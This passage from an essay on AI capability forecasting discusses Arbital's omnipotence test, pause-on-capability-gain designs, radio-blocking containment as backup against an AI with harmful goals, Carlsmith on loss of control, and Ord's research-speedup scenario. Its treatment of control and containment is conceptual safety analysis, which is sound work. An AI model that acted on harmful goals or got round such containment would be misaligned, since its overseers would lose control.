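If a new safeguard takes a year to develop and test after AI reaches human level, the plan works in the first four rows and fails in the last. Every row has the same ceiling and none has a singular date, so a developer can't use either fact to choose between the plans. Burtsev chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, not to predict dates, and based the slowest case on expert surveys that now look far too cautious.

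A system that reaches c_max has reached all the lower levels, but a safeguard that works at c_max may fail below it. For example, an instruction to stop and ask for help in unfamiliar situations is useless to a system that can't recognize them. A safety claim for a whole range of capability therefore has to cover the lower levels separately.

### The omnipotence test

The 400-bit key rests on the assumption that an attacker has to try every key, but the attacker might find another method. *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an Arbital page by Yudkowsky and other editors, proposes a way to expose such assumptions. Designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If they predict that it might then do something destructive, they should treat that as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such power.

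The rationale is that nobody can be very confident about what an advanced AI won't discover or be able to do, so a design shouldn't depend on such guesses. Arbital compares the test to NASA finding that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment were due for a century, the engineers would conclude that the program had a serious bug, which the planetary case had merely happened to reveal.

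An AI can pass the test either by using unlimited power well or by noticing that something strange has happened and shutting down. A design that relies on programmers to notice sudden gains in ability and press a pause button fails, because it assumes they will have time to react. A design in which the AI itself pauses after any gain the programmers haven't approved could pass. An AI that considers only the kinds of plans its users have approved could also pass, because new powers wouldn't add to the approved list.

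Arbital still accepts precautions that rely on finite estimates, such as putting the computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. These are a backup in case the AI turns out to have harmful goals, and they only have to work against "realistic amounts of power".

The test can reject designs that are safe at every level AI could actually reach. For example, it rejects the 400-bit key but accepts the one-time pad. A commenter on Arbital, whom another participant calls Paul, objected to applying such a standard to systems made of many parts. Paul thought it very ambitious to demand safety even if one part became omniscient and the others did not, given that designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap in ability the system can tolerate. The reply was that the system should detect a growing gap and limit the stronger part or shut down. That is good advice if detection is reliable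 and takes few resources, but it doesn't show that a design without such detection is dangerous.

Joe Carlsmith objects to a similar standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*. He argues that solving the problem shouldn't require building AI that people would happily trust with arbitrary power. A later version of the essay defines the problem by the goals of avoiding a loss of control and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence. Its opening line distinguishes handling the problem from solving it forever or completely. Someone could handle it for all capability levels up to some c_max without having a solution for every level.

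The omnipotence test is therefore better for finding hidden assumptions than for deciding whether to approve a system. If a design fails the test, its developers should state the capability level at which it stops being safe and estimate the chance that AI will reach that level before they can replace the design. A small chance may be acceptable if the estimate is reliable. If they can't estimate it, Arbital's requirement that the design not depend on such an estimate becomes much more reasonable.

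### Decisions that need only finite levels

An intelligence explosion could be dangerous without changing the shape of the capability curve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers AI that speeds up research tenfold, so that progress follows A(10t) instead of A(t). Exponential growth would remain exponential, and a curve with a ceiling would keep the same ceiling. But each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace, which Ord thinks would introduce many of the dangers of an explosion.

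A tenfold speed-up would cut the time from now until each first crossing, T(c), to a tenth of what it was. A six-month safety review would then span five years' worth of progress at the old rate. A company three months behind the leader would be two and a half years behind at that rate, and Ord worries that these wider gaps would encourage a winner-take-all race. He also expects larger jumps between models, which would give society fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

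Most of the policies Ord lists as possible responses depend on finite quantities too. A regulator who wants to pause development at a given level needs to know how soon AI might reach it. A regulator who wants to limit how much capability can rise each month needs to know the time between levels. A company deciding when a safeguard must be ready needs an early estimate of T(c), perhaps the date by which AI has a 10% chance of reaching c. None of these decisions requires knowing whether capability would eventually pass every level.

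A guarantee that a system will stay safe however capable its successors become covers infinitely many levels of capability. Developers who want such a guarantee need an argument that works for all of them, like the proof that a one-time pad stays secure however much computing power an attacker has.

### When an infinite model is good enough

Infinite models are often simpler than finite ones, and there is no reason to give them up if the error is small enough and someone can calculate it. When the power law starts from a capability of 1, for example, the first-crossing time is

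T(c) = t\* × (1 − 1/c^(r−1))

with both dates counted from the start. A forecaster who uses the singular date t\* in place of T(c) is therefore late by a fraction 1/c^(r−1) of t\*. For a level of a million, the error is about 6% if r is 1.2 but 76% if r is 1.02, which is why t\* was a fair estimate in one of the earlier examples and a poor one in the other.

Continuous growth is another idealisation whose accuracy depends on the growth rate. It assumes that an economy reinvests its gains in infinitely many, infinitely small steps, so the forecaster doesn't have to calculate each one. Roodman suggests that this may be accurate enough at a growth rate of 1% a year but not at 1% an hour. If gains are reinvested only once a year, the continuous model overstates annual growth by about 0.005 percentage points at the lower rate. At the higher rate, it predicts growth by a factor of about 10³⁸ in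 a year, while yearly reinvestment gives a factor of about 89.

Neither calculation is any help with questions about t\* itself, where the model has no value to compare with anything.

### A vague forecast rewritten

Take the forecast "Recursive self-improvement will soon make AI arbitrarily capable." It has no measure, no date and no level, so nothing that happened could show it to be wrong. With the invented numbers from the worked example, a finite version could read:

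- **Measure:** how many times cheaper a fixed set of AI research tasks has become since the start of 2027, at the same standard and the same resource prices.
- **Budget:** at most one gigawatt for developing and running the system.
- **By the start of 2035:** a 69% chance that the tasks are at least 10 times cheaper, 29% for 100 times, 27% for 1,000 times and 7% for a million times.
- **Not by 2100:** a 2% chance for 10 times, 5% for 100 times, 10% for 1,000 times and 30% for a million times.
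- **Above a million times:** no forecast.

The year 2100 stands in for "never" because nobody could confirm that something will never happen. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 already has a level and a date, but it would still need an agreed list of tasks and a budget. If the research tasks are only eight times cheaper at the start of 2035, the first level will not have been reached, an outcome with a 31% chance in the rewritten forecast.
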